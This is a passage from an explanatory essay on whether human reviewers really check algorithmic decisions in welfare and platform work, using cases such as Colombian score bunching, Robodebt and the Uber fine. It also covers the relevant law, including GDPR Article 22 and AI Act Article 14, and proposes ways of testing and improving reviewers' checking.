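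When they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so in most places any manipulation must have affected the answers, not just the final score. They also found about 415,000 people in families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others from the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

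Bunching can occur without manipulation, so Camacho and Conover checked for other causes. Separate household surveys, which nobody had a reason to manipulate, showed no jump at 47, so a change in the economy couldn't explain the bunching. Officials getting better at finding poor neighbourhoods couldn't explain it either, because the balance of interviews between poorer and richer areas stayed fairly constant. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits their explanation that local politicians were exchanging eligibility for votes.

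Most of these people were not caseworkers drifting into a new role, and the study doesn't show how common that drift is. But the method would suit a benefits office. A jump that appears soon after staff learn how the program treats an entry suggests that some of them are choosing inputs for their effects. The jump alone can't show whether they are correcting a bad rule, helping friends or taking bribes. The absence of a jump doesn't rule out a change of role, because caseworkers who only enter data and no longer have a view of the right result have no reason to aim for the threshold.

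#### When notes start to sound like the form

A caseworker's notes may also start to use the form's wording. An early note might read, "Drives a taxi some weekends, sleeps at his sister's when the flat is too cold." Three years later, she might write "irregular income, household of one" about a man in the same situation. An analyst could plot the share of words in each note that also appear in the form's menus over time.

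A rising share would suggest that she now records only what the system can use. It could also mean that a manager introduced a template, that lawyers asked for more consistent wording, or that a language model now drafts the notes. A better test would give a colleague the note without the form and ask for one relevant fact that the form doesn't contain. If most of the recent notes contain none, a later reviewer will have little independent evidence to check the program against, whatever the reason for the change.

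### A plan for one office

Gaube and colleagues still list evaluating human oversight among the field's open problems, partly because legal requirements are hard to turn into tests. But an office can learn a good deal by combining a few of these measures. Suppose it has ten caseworkers who each handle 300 claims a week.

1. The director first finds out whether each caseworker sees the ranking and the file and is allowed to change the result. If she isn't, she is not overseeing those claims, and the office doesn't need a test to prove it.
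2. For one week each quarter, an observer records how much time goes to input work and how much to checking after the program has ranked a claim.
3. Each caseworker gets six invented claims a week, three ranked wrongly and three correctly. Someone else has already filled in the forms, so at three minutes each they take 18 minutes.
4. For six real claims a week, each caseworker writes down her own decision before she sees the ranking.
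5. An experienced colleague examines a random sample of overrides and a random sample of agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements and asking for a documented reason for them as well as for disagreements. The office could ask for reasons in the sample only, so that the paperwork doesn't use up the time for checking.
6. An analyst looks for bunching and repeated entries in the records that the office already keeps.

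In 13 weeks, the ten caseworkers would see 390 wrongly ranked invented claims. If they caught 30% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 35%, much narrower than for one person who saw forty. This treats the claims as independent, so the true interval is somewhat wider if some caseworkers are much better than others. The ten would also make 780 blind judgements. If 5% of these differed from the program's, the office would have 39 disagreements to examine.

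Combining these measures helps identify the cause as well as the problem. If caseworkers catch few planted errors and have almost no time left after typing, the office should shorten the form or reduce the caseload. If they miss the errors despite having plenty of time, it should look at their training or at how much they trust the program. If they judge cases well without the ranking but abandon those judgements when it appears, more training in spotting fraud probably won't help. If bunching appears while overrides are rare, someone should ask the caseworkers which rule they are getting round, and make it safe for them to answer.

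#### What happens when the measure becomes a target

All of these measures become less informative once people's pay or reputation depends on them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This happens even with honest caseworkers if they give some attention to the number their manager watches.

| Measure | How people can improve the number without checking better |
|---|---|
| Time spent checking | Leave the file open while doing something else |
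| Override rate | Override claims where the change makes little difference |
| Planted errors caught | Learn what invented claims look like, or object to far more claims |
| Blind judgements | Stick to the first answer to seem independent, or guess what the program will say |
| Bunching | Choose entries that put the score well below the threshold |
| Wording of notes | Add a personal detail that has nothing to do with the decision |

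Keeping individual scores out of decisions about pay and discipline would slow this down, and so would reporting most results for the team as a whole. The planted errors also need to be replaced regularly. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, but hit rates still rose until the test could barely separate its best screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with the ones that nearly everyone finds.

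## What the law requires and what has been tried to keep people checking

An office whose caseworkers no longer check the ranking may have a legal problem as well as a practical one. Several laws treat a decision differently when a person takes part in it, so courts and regulators need a way to tell whether that person is making the decision or is merely present.

### Would a full-time translator count?

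Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. This right has exceptions, for instance when the person has consented or when a national law authorises the decision and protects their interests.

Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that "solely", read literally, would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by adding any person at all. Regulators read the word more strictly. Green quotes guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator warns that a decision can still fall under Article 22 when a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the competence and authority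 to change the decision and must weigh all the relevant information.

A full-time translator would fail this test. An input translator finishes her work before the decision is made, and an output translator starts hers afterwards. If nobody else considers the claim, the decision is solely automated, no matter how long the translators worked on it. The program may still be legal, but only if the office can rely on one of the exceptions.

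The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human signature. The court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, an applicant could have got no explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, or from SCHUFA, which would have had no duty to give one. The court set no threshold for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. By this reasoning, the benefits office would still fall under Article 22 if a colleague signed whatever the ranking suggested.

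Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk category includes many systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

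Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to interpret the system's output and reverse it, so an input translator who never sees the ranking wouldn't satisfy it, nor would an output translator who can't change the ranking. But a caseworker with a training certificate, a view of the list and an override button might formally satisfy it even if she spends the whole day typing, because the article concentrates on what she is able to do and doesn't specify how much time she needs to do it.

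The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. It has separate rules for people who oversee and people who explain:

- Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These people need the authority to override, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work.
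- Under Article 11, workers can get an explanation of a decision and talk to a contact person about the reasons for it. They can also request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

The contact person that Article 11 requires a platform to employ is close to an output translator. A translator who understood the system could do this job well, but she couldn't also be the overseer in Article 10 unless she could change the decisions. The protection from dismissal is also valuable. If naviHealth's care coordinators had had similar protection, it would have been riskier to discipline them for approving days that the program hadn't predicted.

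Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. An operator acting as a translator would probably fail the test, because preparing a decision isn't the same as taking it. Failing matters less than it did, because the Act allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

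A British office could therefore admit that its caseworker is a translator, call the decisions automated and offer these safeguards instead. That would at least be honest, but the family would have to ask for a review, and by then the money would already be late.

### Missed deadlines and a large fine

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a report by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted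 three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

Platforms must involve workers' representatives when they evaluate their systems, which is particularly difficult in Germany. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes a January 2026 ruling by the Federal Labour Court that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council. The new law will have to provide another way to consult these workers.

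The GDPR already applies throughout the EU, and breaking it can lead to large fines. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

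Rijo (2026) explains in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that nobody assessed these cases before the software acted, so the fine doesn't show how regulators would treat a nominal reviewer. A closer example is an earlier Dutch case in which Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the dismissals of several drivers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that this involvement was little more than symbolic.

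### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green thinks stricter wording won't solve the problem. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. He compared each approach with research on how people use algorithms.

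The first approach misses most controversial cases because a person already makes the final decision in them. The second relies on people to recognise bad outputs, which they generally do poorly. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms, but frequently to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. The third approach adds explanations and warnings against relying on the machine. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

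His second objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. If legislators believe that a person will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether an agency should use the program at all. The agency can also praise the algorithm when things go well but blame its staff when they don't. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

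Some of the guidance also treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. A manager worried about this could ask for more overrides, whether or not they improved the results.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency first has to justify the program in writing, and then the public or an elected body has to approve it before the agency can use it. For the benefits office, the first stage would involve several questions:

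1. Is this a use that the government should ban outright, whatever the accuracy?
2. How much does the decision depend on individual circumstances, and how reliable is the program? If it needs a lot of discretion and the program is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the program is reliable, the program can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the program helps them.
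3. Can staff oversee it? The office would test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with caseworkers, and continue monitoring after it introduced the program.

For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

This process would make it hard to hide that a caseworker had become a full-time translator, because the director would have to show that she catches errors before counting her as a safeguard. But an agency that writes its own justification has an interest in making it persuasive, and a council that approves a program in March may not notice that the form has grown by December. The evidence against overseers is also less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions an evaluation of a child welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,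 in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The later bail trial in Wisconsin found that the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper on human oversight reaches similar conclusions by describing twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken, each with an example.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
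| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British health chatbot missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI suggested the wrong answer |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's reoffending score |
| The person has the authority to decide | Advisers to the UK exams regulator couldn't change its 2020 grading algorithm |
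| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggled to override an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX |
| The person has a workable way to override | Polish job centres gave advisers little time or guidance for overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | Many cancer doctors lacked the time to challenge IBM Watson's recommendations |
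| People know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in using a violence risk score |
| People are able to do it | The safety driver of Uber's test car was distracted |
| People will have the right intentions | Australian officials had targets for the number of debt notices they issued |

Polish job centres show how overseers can lose their powers without a change in the rules. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules let advisers change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

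These examples are mostly well-known failures, so they show that each assumption can be wrong but not how often it is. An experiment by the European Commission's research centre provides better evidence about intentions. It tested 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, giving some of them recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. Employers therefore can't rely on staff to correct for a goal the employers set themselves.

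### Why keep the duty at all?

Green objects to treating a person's presence as proof that a system is safe. He doesn't want governments to remove people and let algorithms run alone, and there are good reasons to keep requiring human oversight while demanding better proof of safety.

A council can decide whether the benefits office should use a ranking program, but someone else has to notice that the taxi driver's rent is due on Friday and be able to act on his case before he loses the money. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. A person who examined the evidence first might have spared some of them a period without income, although the survey can't show how many.

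A legal duty also gives people something to enforce. *A window of opportunity at risk* (Witzak, 2026) argues that Germany should give platform workers enforceable rights to an explanation and a human review, but that individual rights achieve little without collective organisation. A driver acting alone may not know which records to ask for, whereas a union can compare hundreds of cases.

The objection that people oversee badly is strongest against laws that require only that a human be involved, and much weaker against laws that also require evidence, from planted errors or blind judgements, that the human catches mistakes. None of the four laws clearly requires such a test. Adding one would bring them closer to Green's proposal and would also expose an office that had appointed a translator rather than an overseer.

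### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The best-studied remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's output. Green cites two studies in which this improved how people worked with algorithms, one by Buçinca and colleagues and one he conducted with Chen. Both recruited members of the public online. Deciding first didn't help overall when 48 doctors and medical students judged heart sounds. The EDPS recommends the method for non-urgent tasks and suggests that auditors examine whether it works in each setting. Such checks seem sensible, since a person's first answer is useful only if she is prepared to defend it.

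Practice with failures may help too. The EDPS cites a process-control experiment indicating that people show less automation bias if they encountered the system's mistakes during training. It recommends giving operators a sample of real failures and instructions for responding to them. For the caseworker, one of these could be a monthly rent that the program read as weekly. Green warns that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and training can't help someone who never sees the list.

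Automating the input addresses the translator's problem more directly. The evidence comes mainly from the ten airline crews in NASA's simulator, who reported the least work when they used the autopilot without programming a route. The researchers did not test whether the crews used their spare attention for checking.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this remedy can go wrong. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. The tax records gave annual income, which the program often spread evenly over the year. If a woman earned $26,000 in the first six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, the program would assign her $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. A caseworker who had typed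 in her payslips would have known when she was working. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without review because their targets rewarded volume. An office that automates its input should therefore check that the new data is as detailed as the old, and use the time it saves for review.

Another option is to have one person enter a case and another review it. The NASA crews divided their work in a similar way, with one pilot mostly flying while the other typed. The AI Act will require two people to separately confirm many facial recognition matches before anyone acts on them. For critical decisions, the EDPS recommends a second reviewer, who can either check the first person's decision or judge the case without knowing what the first person decided. Judging separately lets both people work at the same time and makes one person's mistake less likely to influence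 the other.

But a second reviewer can be a poor use of time. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent. Two reviewers checking the same claim would catch 84%, because both would miss only 40% × 40% = 16%. With the same review hours, though, they could cover only half the claims. Out of 100 errors, one reviewer on every claim would catch 60, while two on half the claims would catch 42. The office should probably give most claims one reviewer who didn't enter them, and add a second when a family could lose its home.

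A reviewer who didn't enter the case also has less information about it, because she hasn't met the claimant or noticed which payslip looked odd. The person who did enter it needs a free-text field for recording these details, rather than a drop-down menu.

### Remedies that are still mostly proposals

Protecting time for checking makes obvious sense, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, citing research that automation bias gets worse when people have to decide quickly. That research doesn't show how much better reviewers would do with an extra hour. A fair trial would give half the caseworkers an extra hour and compare how many planted errors each group caught.

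The extra staff time is easier to calculate. With a seven-minute form and a three-minute check, each claim takes ten minutes, so a caseworker with a 480-minute day can handle 48 claims, compared with 60 using the five-minute form. An office with ten caseworkers would need the equivalent of two and a half more to keep up. It could avoid hiring them by returning to the shorter form, so it may be worth asking whether anyone uses the answers to the newer questions.

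Rotation is also largely untested as a way to keep skills. The EDPS proposes rotating overseers, but to keep them impartial, an idea it takes from the legal scholar Johann Laux. A benefits office could adapt this by having caseworkers enter claims one week and review colleagues' claims the next. They would keep their knowledge of bad data and regularly see how it affects the ranking. They could also judge a few claims each week without the program and later compare their judgments with what investigators found.

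The Norwegian colonoscopy trial offers only indirect support, because its doctors had never stopped looking for growths themselves and nobody had assigned them practice sessions. A caseworker who hasn't judged a claim for five years may need much more practice than a few claims each week.

Some agencies, including the one in Allegheny County, require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for certain overrides, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Green lists this requirement among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. An office could instead ask for a written reason for agreeing too, so that "I agree because the rent matches the lease" takes as long to write as an objection.

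If each reason took one minute to give, sixty claims would take an hour, which is all the time the seven-minute form leaves for checking. Asking for reasons on only a random sample would avoid this, but the software should choose the sample after the caseworker has decided the claims. Otherwise, she might read only those claims carefully.
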